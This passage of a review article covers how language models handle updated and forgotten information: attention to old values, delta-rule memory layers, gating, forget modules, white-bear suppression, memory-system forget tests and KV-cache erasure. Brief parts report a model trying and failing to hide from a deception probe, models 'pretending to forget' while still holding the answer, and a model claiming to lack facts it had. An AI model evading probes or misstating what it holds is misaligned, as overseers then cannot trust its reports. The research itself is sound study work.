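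Imprecise attention seems to explain only a small share of the true matches that models overlook. Gong tracked the five most important heads in each model. On missed matches, they attended more to a neighbouring letter than to the correct one 16% of the time at N = 2, and 7–8% at N = 3 and 4. On roughly half of the misses, these heads attended to the right place, but their output already pointed to the wrong answer. On about a third, their output pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

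Gong next tried two repairs. The first sharpened attention by dividing the scores of the top three heads by 0.67 before the softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them. The second weakened the competing letters. Gong found the 19 dimensions of the residual stream that distinguish the 20 letters in the task, and removed half of what each earlier letter had there, except at the target:

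h′ = h − ½Ph

where h is the vector at an earlier position and P keeps only the part of it that identifies the letter.

Gong scored both repairs with d′, which measures how well a model's responses separate matches from non-matches and is zero at chance. Sharpening raised d′ by a median of 0.05, while weakening the competing letters raised it by a median of 0.60, with gains in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In Qwen2.5-14B at N = 3, weakening them raised d′ from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the model's unaided score at N = 2. Removing 19 random dimensions had no effect.

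A simple formula shows why weakening competitors should help:

d′ = (S + β) / √(σ_D² + σ_z²)

S is the true signal, β is the bias that competing letters introduce, σ_D² is the variation they add and σ_z² is all other noise. Lures make non-matches look like matches, so β is negative. Weakening the competitors brings β closer to zero and shrinks σ_D², and both changes raise d′. The formula also predicts that removing the competing letters completely should work better than removing half, but it gave a smaller median gain of 0.46. Gong's formula does not explain this result.

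Xiong and colleagues also improved performance by suppressing information about the letters. Their method is narrower and removes a single direction at the positions of the answers. When Gong repeated it, d′ rose by only 0.11. Xiong and colleagues saw the largest gains in the weakest models, whereas Gong's gains grew with model size.

Both studies found that a two-layer transformer can solve the task when trained to, which counts against Wang and Sun's suggestion that poor resistance to interference is inherent in transformers. But in the models they tested, ordinary training did not reliably produce the ability to avoid these errors.

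### Do the two explanations conflict?

Guo and colleagues blame attention that drifts towards old values, while Gong blames what happens after attention has found the right item. Much of this disagreement comes from differences between their tasks.

In the overwrite task, the question names a variable, and every old assignment contains the same name. A head that searches for the name will find all of them, and only their order distinguishes the current one. In a missed N-back match, the letter the head is searching for is at the target, so the search leads to the right place. An old-value error is more like a false alarm to a lure, where the model finds the right content in the wrong position. Gong found that in 91–96% of these false alarms, a neighbouring letter, usually the lure, received more attention than the target. Compared this way, the two studies' findings about where attention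 goes are consistent.

A model answers a question about a variable by copying a value, so attending to the old value is most of what it takes to produce the error. In the N-back task, however, a model that attends to a lure can still answer "no match" if it uses the information about how far back the letter was. Gong's probes found this information in the models even when they accepted the lure, so the N-back errors involve a failure to use it. The preference errors may involve a similar failure, since the current value is still readable in the final layer.

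Gong's finding that sharpening barely helps is consistent with the attention explanation of old-value errors. Sharpening widens the existing gap between scores, so it helps only if the right item already scores highest. In the Pythia-160M head described above, the current value scored on average 0.26 below the strongest old value on errors, giving it odds of 0.77 to one against that old value. Sharpening by Gong's factor would lower those odds to 0.68 to one. Redirecting attention, as Guo and colleagues did, can raise the current value's score above the old one's.

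Weakening the competing letters improved performance, but that doesn't show that the problem is in readout either. Gong weakened the letters at every layer, which also weakened them in the keys that heads use to find a lure. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, the trials on which attention had gone to the wrong place, and the models detected true matches about as often as before. The intervention may have worked partly by keeping attention away from lures. A better test would remove the letters from the value vectors and leave the keys alone.

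Attention to old values is the better-supported explanation for wrong answers to direct questions about an updated fact, at least in Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-160M. For missed matches in the N-back task, Gong gives strong evidence of a later failure. Losing the right information did not cause the errors in either case.

### Which models avoid the error?

Most of the models in these experiments are small or several generations old. Guo and colleagues also tested newer ones on a long conversation containing 256 old values of one variable. GPT-4o answered with an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with longer reasoning, got all 36 right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34. GPT-5 did much worse in Chattaraj and Raj's experiment, but the sequences there updated 46 categories at once.

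The newer models also used updated facts well when they had to act on them. In one test, they booked venues or scheduled meetings after a series of changes to the requirements, some of which withdrew earlier changes. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the best option on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The remaining responses were incomplete or in the wrong format, and none was a usable decision based on outdated requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, gave the current value in all 50 dialogues that it checked for the researchers. But those dialogues were easy, and GPT-4o made no errors on the full set.

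Strong models still often fail when the updates are much harder. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move parcels or software builds among 16 slots, then asked models what one slot contained at the end. Models had to ignore some operations because they were cancelled or took place only in a test environment. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 right. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18, and another nine of its responses were cut off at the length limit. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

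All 13 of the wrong answers that Opus completed named something that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence of proactive interference, because with only 16 items moving around for so long, almost any wrong item will have been in the slot at some point. In one case, Opus correctly traced the contents backwards through 210 moves before it misread a single operation. An old binding need not have caused this slip in a long calculation.

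Irrelevant operations do seem to contribute. GPT-5.6 Sol got none of four trial logs fully right, but it got all four right when the researchers cancelled the operations that did not affect the answer. This could mean that the irrelevant operations competed with the relevant ones, or just that the model had less to work through. A simpler task shows a similar gap between holding information and working with it. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models repeated lists of digits almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when they had to reverse them.

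## Can a network be built or trained to remove old associations?

The models in the previous section keep every old value in the cache and have to ignore it. A network can instead store its associations in a single fixed-size memory and subtract the outdated ones. Both the SOB-CS model of human memory and some layers in recent language models do this, but they subtract different things.

### Subtracting what was stored or what comes back

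Suppose the memory is a matrix S. To bind a value v to a key k, the network multiplies every entry of v by every entry of k and adds the resulting grid of products, v kᵀ, to S. To retrieve the value, it multiplies S by the key. In SOB-CS, the key stands for a list position and the value for a word. The operations are:

| Operation | New memory |
|---|---|
| Store a binding | S + v kᵀ |
| Antilearning, as in SOB-CS | S − v kᵀ |
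| Delta-rule erasure | S − (S k) kᵀ |
| Delta-rule update | S − (S k) kᵀ + v_new kᵀ |

Antilearning subtracts the value that went in. The delta rule subtracts whatever the key retrieves now, including anything that other bindings contribute.

Suppose two keys of length one, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), are paired with the values 1 and 2. The memory is 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). Because the keys overlap, neither retrieves exactly its own value. The network then removes the first pair.

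| | Memory | First key retrieves | Second key retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| After antilearning | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 2 |
| After delta-rule erasure | (0, 1.6) | 0 | 1.28 |

Antilearning restores the second pair, but the first key still retrieves 1.2. That 1.2 comes entirely from the second pair, because the memory is now exactly what it would have been if the network had never stored the first. Delta-rule erasure makes the first key retrieve nothing but corrupts what the second key retrieves. If the keys were at right angles, the two methods would give the same result and neither problem would arise. In SOB-CS, however, neighbouring list positions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so they are not at right angles.

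Antilearning also requires the original value. If the network looked it up, it would retrieve 2.2 instead of 1, and subtracting 2.2 is delta-rule erasure. This is a small version of the problem that Dames and colleagues raise for removing a word after a delay. SOB-CS partly solves it during recall by replacing the blurred pattern it retrieves with a known item, usually the closest match. A removal step that did the same could subtract exactly the right word, but it could occasionally subtract a completely wrong one.

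Both methods can also partly remove an association. In SOB-CS, the strength of antilearning grows with the time available, reaching 78% of its maximum after one second and 95% after two. Fitting the model to later data on how often distractors intrude in recall requires a much slower rate. In a delta-rule layer, the network computes a strength β from the current token, and a β of 0.9 leaves a tenth of what the key retrieved before.

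In the example, both methods make the old value absent in the strict sense, because the final memory would be the same whatever the first value had been. That depends on how the second pair was stored. The second key already retrieved 0.6 from the first pair, so a delta-rule layer would have added only 1.4 times the second key. The memory would be (1.84, 1.12), and erasing the first key would leave (0, 1.12). If the first value had been 3, the same steps would leave (0, 0.16). The first key retrieves nothing in either case, but the old value still affects what the second key retrieves.

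### Language models with a memory that overwrites

Linear attention layers use such a matrix in place of a growing cache. For each token, the layer computes a key, a value and a query, updates S with the key and value, and multiplies S by the query. Because S has a fixed size, it can keep only a limited number of associations separate. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks* that the number of keys at right angles to each other can't exceed the number of dimensions in a key, so in a longer text some keys must overlap.

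Earlier designs dealt with this in one of two ways. Mamba2 multiplies the whole memory by a number α between 0 and 1 at every step, which weakens needed and unneeded associations alike. DeltaNet applies the delta rule, which changes one association at a time and can't quickly clear the memory when the subject changes. Yang and colleagues combined the two in Gated DeltaNet:

Sₜ = α(Sₜ₋₁ − β(Sₜ₋₁k)kᵀ) + βv kᵀ

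The layer replaces a single association when α is near 1 and erases almost everything when α is near 0. The network computes α from its input, so this decay is more closely controlled than the passive decay that psychologists debate.

Yang and colleagues tested how well the three designs, in models with 1.3 billion parameters, could retrieve one fact hidden in a long text. When the fact was a pass-key in a text of about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet retrieved it 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba2 30.4%. When it was a number in a text of about 4,000 tokens, the rates were 18.6% for DeltaNet, 56.2% for Mamba2 and 92.2% for Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet, the combined design, is clearly better overall, though its rate on the second task fell to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens. Nothing in these texts overwrote the hidden fact, so the tests measure how well a small memory keeps needed information,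 which is only indirect evidence about whether it drops outdated information.

The delta rule also erases only at the key it is writing to. If a user says "I eat gluten-free" and later "these days it's Mediterranean for me", the layer replaces the old diet only to the extent that both sentences produce similar keys. Otherwise the old association stays until it decays or a later key happens to match it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, give the layer a second address e, where it can erase before it writes at k. With the decay left out, the update is

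Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − γe eᵀ)(I − βk kᵀ) + βv kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and γ is the strength of the extra erasure. The erasure comes first so that it can't remove what the layer has just written. A query at right angles to e retrieves the same thing before and after this step.

Li and colleagues trained language models of two sizes, one with 2.5 billion parameters and one with 25 billion, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token. Their rule did best at both sizes, and in the larger model this included long-context tests of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The layers used the extra erasure most when decay was weak, which suggests that the erasure clears some of what decay would otherwise clear.

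It is less certain that e corresponds to outdated facts. The average absolute cosine between e and k was about 0.105, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the two addresses have different roles. Two random directions in 128 dimensions, a common size for an attention head, would average about 0.07. The low figure therefore shows that the layers erase at a different address from the one they write to, but not that the erased address holds the outdated fact.

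### Most of these models keep a second record

Delta-rule layers are now used in a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters. Qwen's model card lists 60 layers in 15 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one ordinary attention layer with a gate. Hugging Face's blog post *Qwen3.5* traces this design to the earlier Qwen3-Next.

Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 scales up the company's much smaller Kimi Linear. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3 has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention (a version of the gated delta rule in which each entry of the key has its own rate of decay) and 24 layers that attend to the whole preceding text. GLM-5.3-Flash also combines the two kinds of layer.

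Developers keep some ordinary attention because it doesn't discard exact details from far back in a text, which makes it better at looking them up. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), each delta layer in Kimi Linear keeps a fixed-size matrix and a short window of recent inputs, while each attention layer keeps a vector of 576 numbers for every token. When the user changes diet, the delta layers may overwrite "gluten-free" in their matrices, but the attention layers still hold a vector for each of its tokens.

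The overwritten value can also reach the attention layers indirectly. Suppose the user asks for a recipe before changing diet. A delta layer retrieves "gluten-free" and adds it to the residual stream, from which the next attention layer computes a vector and caches it. When the delta layer later erases the association, the cached vector doesn't change. Both routes follow from the architecture, but experiments are needed to measure how often they cause hybrid models to give an old value.

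K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps the 69 delta layers but limits what the 24 attention layers read. A small component called an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query there. An old value outside the selection has no direct influence through that layer on that step, which ordinary softmax can't guarantee. Raschka notes that earlier tokens remain available for selection at the next step, so this resembles temporary removal in people.

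Kimi K3 also uses no positional encoding, so the scores in its attention layers don't depend directly on how far back a value is. If these layers favour the latest value, they must be using information about token order that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. The delta layers could supply this information, since they process tokens in sequence. A hybrid might therefore get better at choosing the current value even though the old one remains in its cache.

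### Training a transformer to use only the latest value

Transformers can learn to make that choice without special layers. In many models of the human brain, circuits linking the prefrontal cortex to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, work like gates. An input gate controls what enters working memory and where it is stored, and an output gate controls which item a person uses. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, tested whether a transformer would develop something similar when trained on a task psychologists designed to study these gates.

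The task has two registers, each holding one symbol. At each step the model receives an instruction (store or ignore), a register and a symbol. It outputs whether the symbol matches the one in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. Traylor and colleagues trained a transformer on this task for 60 passes through 100,000 sequences. The transformer had two layers, two attention heads per layer and no MLPs.

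A model can be right 80% of the time on this task without discarding any old symbols, by answering "same" whenever the symbol has been stored in that register at any earlier point in the sequence. To do better, it has to disregard symbols that later ones have replaced. The model that Traylor and colleagues analysed got everything right.

The transformer's first layer gathers each instruction, register and symbol into the vector at the symbol's position. In the second layer, the keys act as the input gate. Steps marked "ignore" received 0.4% of the attention, while steps marked "store" received 86.8%. The queries act as the output gate by selecting the register. To test this, Traylor and colleagues changed "store" to "ignore" at the step that held the answer and copied only the resulting keys into the original run. Attention moved away from that step and the answer changed in every test. When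 they copied in a query for the other register, attention moved to that register's current symbol.

In another test, they altered the key of the latest symbol so that it seemed to belong to the other register. The model then answered with the symbol that the latest one had replaced, so the old binding was still intact and retrievable. A position's keys can't depend on later text, so the model could not use them to block access to a symbol after storing it. Instead, it learned to prefer the newest match, which is enough for perfect answers but leaves the old bindings in place.

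Training on even this tiny task did not reliably produce gates. Of 20 more models that differed only in their random starting weights, five reached 100% accuracy and the others scored between 94% and 99.99%. Many of those others failed the tests for gating, so a model can answer nearly every question correctly by some other method.

Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) extended the work in a paper also called *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, and found that the training data determine which gates develop. When each register had its own symbols and ignored steps had a third set, the models could memorise what to do with each symbol and developed neither gate. When ignored symbols came from the registers' own sets, the models had to attend to the instruction and learned an input gate. They learned an output gate only when the registers shared symbols, so that a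 symbol no longer indicated which register it belonged to.

Models with both gates were more accurate on new combinations of symbol and register. Soni and colleagues withheld 5% of the symbols from each register during training, then tested the models on the missing combinations. Accuracy was 99.7%, and 95.3% when they withheld 60%. Models trained on the two easier tasks scored 77.2% and 88.6% on unfamiliar combinations.

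Adding a third register brought accuracy down to 95.4%, and doubling the training didn't help. The whole sequence was still in the input, so the models hadn't run out of storage. Models that had first learned the two-register task passed 95% within a few rounds of training on the harder one, while those that had first learned an easy version gained much less. Soni and colleagues conclude that the models were limited by how well they learned to manage the registers. Their evidence comes from very small models and a single task in which an explicit token marks every update, a signal users seldom give when they change their minds.

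### A module that marks old entries in the cache

The remaining option is to add a component to an ordinary transformer that finds outdated cache entries and suppresses them. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposes one called SleepGate, modelled loosely on theories that the brain weakens and reorganises memories during sleep. One part flags entries that a later entry on the same subject seems to replace. A small network then gives every entry a retention score r between 0 and 1. The full design would delete entries with low scores and merge some of the others into summaries.

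The version that Xie tested adds 5 ln(r) to each entry's attention score before the softmax, where r is the entry's retention score. This multiplies the entry's weight by r⁵ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, so an entry with a retention score of 0.01 keeps a ten-billionth of its relative weight. Every entry stays in the cache, so the model can recover if a retention score was wrong.

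Xie trained a four-layer transformer with 793,000 parameters, plus about 124,000 for the new parts, on artificial sequences that update one item repeatedly and then ask for its latest value. Each result comes from 200 sequences:

| Values given | Correct | Old-value errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 20 | 30.5% | 55.5% |
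| 30 | 16.5% | 62.0% |

Five alternatives, including an ordinary transformer with a full cache, never got above about 18%. This comparison is weak, because the ordinary transformer was right only 8% of the time even when the item had a single value and there was nothing to forget. It had not learned to look up a value, so its failures with more values are little evidence of interference. SleepGate was also trained with an extra objective that rewarded retrieving the current value, and with labels showing which entries were out of date. Either could account for much of its lead.

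The collapse after ten values is more informative, because training had included sequences of up to 30. Xie suggests that many suppressed entries may together outweigh the current one, or that the module may fail to tell so many similar entries apart. The first explanation can't be right if the scores are as low as 0.01, since 29 entries at a ten-billionth of their weight add up to almost nothing. But if the module gave the old entries scores of 0.5, each would keep about 3% of its weight, and 29 of them would nearly match a current entry with a score of 1 and a similar attention score. The module probably stopped recognising which entries were old. Deleting entries outright would not solve that problem and would make the module's mistakes permanent.

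## What happens when a model is told to forget?

Most users can't retrain a model or add a forgetting module. They can only ask it to forget something or avoid a subject, and the request becomes part of the text the model reads. For example, "Forget that I was gluten-free" adds another mention of "gluten-free" to the context. People have a related problem when they try not to think about something.

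### White bears in people

In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to try not to think of a white bear for five minutes while saying aloud whatever came to mind, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The students kept thinking of it anyway. When the experimenters then told them to think of it, they did so more often than students who had been told to from the start. Psychologists call this ironic rebound.

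Wegner later explained it with two mental processes. One searches for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other monitors for the forbidden thought, and has to keep some version of that thought ready in order to recognise it. If a person is tired or distracted, the search weakens but the monitoring continues, so the thought comes to mind more easily. Dropping an outdated phone number needs no such monitoring, which may be why removal works better than suppression. Similarly, in the fMRI study by Kim and colleagues, a suppressed picture remained easier to decode than a replaced one.

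A language model could represent a forbidden word simply because it has to read the word to understand the instruction. Evidence for a white-bear effect in a model therefore has to show that "don't mention sheep" makes the model represent sheep more strongly than an ordinary mention of sheep would.

### Does a forbidden word become more likely?

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on 5,000 artificial prompts. A typical prompt asks for a text about farm animals, forbids the word "sheep" and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. The distractor could be related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or a repetition of earlier material. The researchers then measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next:

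rebound = log₂ p(word after this distractor) − average log₂ p(word after the longest distractors)

Each extra bit means the word is twice as likely. If "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 just after the instruction and 1 in 16,000 after the longest distractors, the rebound is 4 bits.

Eight models showed clear rebound, and GPT-OSS-20B showed almost none. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rebound was 2.83 bits for related distractors and 0.31 bits for repetition, averaged over all distractor lengths with negative values counted as zero. Mann and colleagues conclude that repetition helps models suppress a word, but in Bloom-560M repetition produced as much rebound as related text.

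The main weakness is that the baseline prompts, those with the longest distractors, also contain the instruction, only further back. A word that has just appeared in a text is often more likely to appear again, so the rebound score could be positive even if the prompt had asked the model to mention sheep. Mann and colleagues also created neutral prompts without the instruction, but they did not use them in the rebound scores they report.

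The results also don't show that distraction makes suppression fail in models, as Wegner's theory says it does in people. Mann and colleagues write that longer distractors intensify the rebound, but in the eight models that clearly showed a rebound, it had halved before distractors reached the 25th percentile of length. This looks more like the effect of a recent mention gradually fading.

To find which attention heads caused the rebound, Mann and colleagues disabled each of the more than 1,000 heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct in turn. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the first eight layers tended to make the forbidden word less likely. The strongest suppressors were in layers 8–13, and the heads that did most to restore the word were in layers 12–17. These heads may respond to the prohibition, or they may copy or avoid recent words whatever the instruction.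 Disabling the same heads when the prompt mentions the word without forbidding it would help distinguish these explanations.

### Less recoverable than a mentioned concept, but far from absent

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, made a comparison closer to the one that Wegner's finding calls for. They gave Llama-3.1-8B writing tasks such as describing an arctic environment. Some prompts added nothing, some asked the model to include a white bear, and some told it not to mention one. The experiment covered 17 concepts and 136 tasks. Linear probes then estimated from the residual stream whether the concept was present, with these average scores at tokens associated with the concept:

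| Layer | Concept absent from prompt | Model told to avoid it | Model told to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

From the middle layers onwards, a forbidden concept was slightly less recoverable than a requested one, but far more recoverable than one the prompt left out. Probes would be expected to score high at tokens that name the concept, so a stricter test told the model not to mention or allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", without naming the bear. With activations averaged over the whole text, the probes scored 0.55 for this prompt, 0.77 when the prompt requested the concept and 0.14 when it was absent. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT showed the same order. But understanding the description requires working out what it refers to, so even this result may reflect the model reading the prompt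 rather than monitoring for the forbidden concept.

The one exception was at the last token in layer 3, where the probe scored 0.67 for a forbidden concept and only 0.37 for a requested one, the pattern that strong rebound would produce. The wording of the prompts may explain this. The example that forbids the concept ends with "white bear", while the one that requests it ends with "in the description", so the last token is closer to the concept's name in the first prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that their experiments did not consistently show the strong rebound seen in people.

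The two studies are compatible because they measure different things against different baselines. Mann and colleagues found that a forbidden word is more likely soon after the instruction than much later. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a forbidden concept is easier to detect than an absent one but usually no easier than a requested one. Both results would follow if naming a word activates it and "do not" only partly reverses that. Neither study lifted the ban and measured what happened next, which is when Wegner's students showed a rebound.

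The attention results are also mixed. On average, Llama-3.1-8B attended slightly less to the concept's tokens when it had to avoid the concept than when it had to include it. Some heads in layers 8–15 did the opposite, and one in layer 14 gave those tokens an extra 6.8% of its attention. These layers overlap with those where Mann and colleagues found restoring heads in a closely related model, but no one has shown that the heads are the same.

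The evidence that forbidden concepts affect the finished text is weaker. Outputs were slightly more similar in meaning to a concept when the prompt forbade it (0.285) than when it was absent from the prompt (0.273). But similarity was higher still (0.297) when the prompt forbade something unrelated, such as flowers, so the increase need not come from the forbidden concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that the model never named a forbidden concept, but they excluded outputs that broke the rule. Their table has 375 outputs for when the concept was forbidden and 408 for when it was absent. If the missing 33 all named the concept, the rate was about 8%, compared with the 10% of outputs that named it spontaneously without any instruction.

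### Hiding an answer that the model can see

The best way to test whether monitoring is the problem is to keep the information in the prompt and change only the instruction. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model questions with their answers and asked it to write reasoning that led from each question to its answer. Some prompts also told it not to reveal the answer until the end.

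They measured how much the visible answer guided each step:

influence = average of [H(next token without the answer) − H(next token with the answer)]

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. On a scale adjusted for comparison, the instruction lowered the word overlap between the reasoning and the answer from 41.9 to 40.2, but raised the answer's influence from 47.5 to 52.5. A more threatening instruction raised it to 52.7.

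Peng and colleagues attribute the increase to monitoring, as in Wegner's theory. The increase is the closest of these results to a white-bear effect, but they did not look for a monitor in the model's activations. It may also occur because reasoning that avoids an answer is easier to predict for a reader who knows what it avoids. The instruction did not make the answer easier to recover from the finished reasoning, as that score fell from 52.3 to 50.6.

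Giving the model something else to focus on worked better. When it wrote an abstract plan, with steps such as "inference" and "evaluation", and then followed it, the answer's influence fell to 33.3. Wegner and colleagues found something similar in 1987. Students told to think of a red Volkswagen if the white bear came to mind had a smaller rebound afterwards.

### Thinking of aquariums while writing about something else

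*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), from Anthropic, tested whether an instruction can change what a model represents while it writes about another subject. Lindsey told Claude models to write a given sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as they wrote. To measure how strongly a model represented the word, Lindsey recorded its activations when it was asked to talk about aquariums, subtracted the average activations for other words, and compared the resulting direction with the model's activations as it wrote the sentence. The baseline was the same measure for other unrelated words.

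All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it above the baseline when told not to think about it. Some of this excess may come from reading the word, since the baseline words did not appear in the prompt. But both prompts contain the word, so its mention alone can't explain the difference between the two instructions. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. Negating a remark, as in "I don't often think about aquariums", made little or no difference, so negation mattered mainly when it told the model what to do.

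The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the end. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation fell to the baseline by the final layer, even when the instruction was to think about the word, but in the older Claude 3 models it did not. Lindsey suggests that newer models may be more confident about the next word of the sentence, which drowns out the signal from the unrelated word. If so, the unrelated word's representation can fall to the baseline without being erased.

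Others have replicated the basic result. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports it in 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters and finds no clear trend with size. Because even the smallest models show the effect, the post favours a simple mechanism in which the instruction marks a word as worth attending to. Lindsey also considers this explanation. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, another LessWrong post, reports a much weaker effect in the same direction.

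This control seems too limited to hide information from an overseer who can read activations. In another test from the 14-model post, a model told to suppress the signal a deception probe relied on could not evade the probe.

### Not saying something and not holding it

A model can also learn to withhold knowledge on request. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to act as if they had forgotten particular information when the prompt called for it. The models did so with up to 95% accuracy and retained 80% of unrelated knowledge. But the correct answer still formed in their middle layers and remained until the last layer, where the models switched to forgetting. Takashiro and colleagues describe this as pretending to forget.

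Even withholding is difficult when a conversation contains a lot to disregard. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICF-Bench, a benchmark of 2,000 multi-turn dialogues in which models have to ignore some information and keep using the rest, without any change to their weights. Models did well when there was nothing to forget but struggled when there was. Better memory did not lead to better forgetting, and the effect of longer contexts varied by scenario. A perfect score would show only that a model can ignore the unwanted information, since removing it would mean editing the context or the KV cache.

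### Asking an agent to delete a memory

Many AI agents also keep notes from earlier conversations in an external store and look them up when needed. Software can erase these notes, so a forget request could actually delete the information. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested whether it does. They wrote 50 long artificial dialogues containing 135 forget requests covering 269 facts. Some requests concerned a single fact, and others a whole category, a period of time or a conclusion the agent could infer.

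Each dialogue had a control version in which small talk replaced the requests. A system got credit for forgetting a fact only if it recalled that fact in the control version, so it could not score well by never storing anything. Further questions tested whether it had kept unrelated facts, could learn new ones and could resist attempts to extract what it should have forgotten.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, as well as models given the whole conversation in their prompt. The first three columns of figures below are percentages for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The overall scores, out of 100, also reflect new learning.

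| System | Forgot on request | Kept other facts | Withstood extraction | Overall, GPT-5.6-Luna | Overall, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Overall, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 28.5 | not tested |
| Naive RAG | 14.7 | 67.3 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| LangMem | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 12.4 | 31.0 | 2.6 |
| Mem0 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
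| A-MEM | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.7 | 20.7 | 17.7 | not tested |
| LightMem | 17.9 | 88.0 | 18.0 | 15.1 | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| SimpleMem | 16.1 | 82.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 9.5 |

No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). That standard is harsh, because a single wrong answer about the request or any of three unrelated facts counts as failure. In the extraction scores, a system gets no credit for withstanding an attempt that also fails in the control version, so a score of 25% does not mean that the other 75% of attempts succeeded. Even so, the systems clearly forgot much less than users asked them to.

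Often the request to forget didn't change the memory store. Naive RAG saves each turn of the conversation and retrieves the ones most relevant to a question. It has no way to delete anything, so it saves the forget request as another turn. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them, so a later request can't remove a fact that's already in them. Mem0 can update its store, but when it failed to forget, it usually repeated word for word the fact it had been asked to forget. When a system keeps the same information as raw text, extracted facts and summaries, deleting one copy leaves the others.

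Some systems instead lost or withheld facts they should have kept. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem deleted facts that no one had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the whole conversation in its prompt and could not delete anything, but it often answered as if it had. Of its 81 failures on questions about unrelated facts, 66 were blanket claims that it did not have the information.

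The gap between what a system output and what it stored was clearest for requests to replace a fact. With the two stronger models, every system returned the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but none scored above 30.5% on resisting attempts to extract the old value, which was still in memory word for word.

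## Does deleting a passage from the cache delete its influence?

Memory systems often failed the tests of forget requests because they kept the text. Suppose instead that software deletes the cached keys and values for "I eat gluten-free." Later tokens can no longer attend to those words, but the model may still act on them.

### Two routes to the answer

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, divide the context into a prefix, a span to erase and a suffix. In the running example, the span is the sentence about the gluten-free diet, and the suffix is everything that follows it. The prefix's cached states can't depend on the span, which comes later, but the suffix's states can. When a new token attends to the cache, each head computes

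output = Σ_prefix w·v + Σ_span w·v + Σ_suffix w·v

where v is a cached value and w is its attention weight. Deleting the span's entries removes the middle sum and closes the direct route, and the softmax shares the freed weight among the remaining entries. But the model computed the suffix's keys and values while it could still see the span, so the span can also reach the answer through the third sum.

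The suffix's keys and values in the first layer contain no information from the span, because the model computes them before any attention. Attention in that layer can then copy information from the span to a later token, such as "recipe". That token's keys and values in higher layers may therefore contain part of the old preference, even though the word itself has nothing to do with diets.

Software can close both routes by keeping the prefix's cache, deleting the span and recomputing the whole suffix. With a prefix of p tokens and a suffix of s tokens, the recomputation takes about ps + s²/2 attention comparisons per head. A prefix of 1,000 tokens and a suffix of 30,000 require about 480 million comparisons per head, even if the deleted span is a single sentence.

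### Erasing one of two numbers

Li and colleagues compared full recomputation with cheaper methods. They hid two sentences in texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The sentences gave different "magic numbers" for the same random key. After the model had processed the text, the researchers tried to erase the earlier sentence with each method, then asked the model to report any number given for that key. An answer was correct only if it contained the later number and nothing else.

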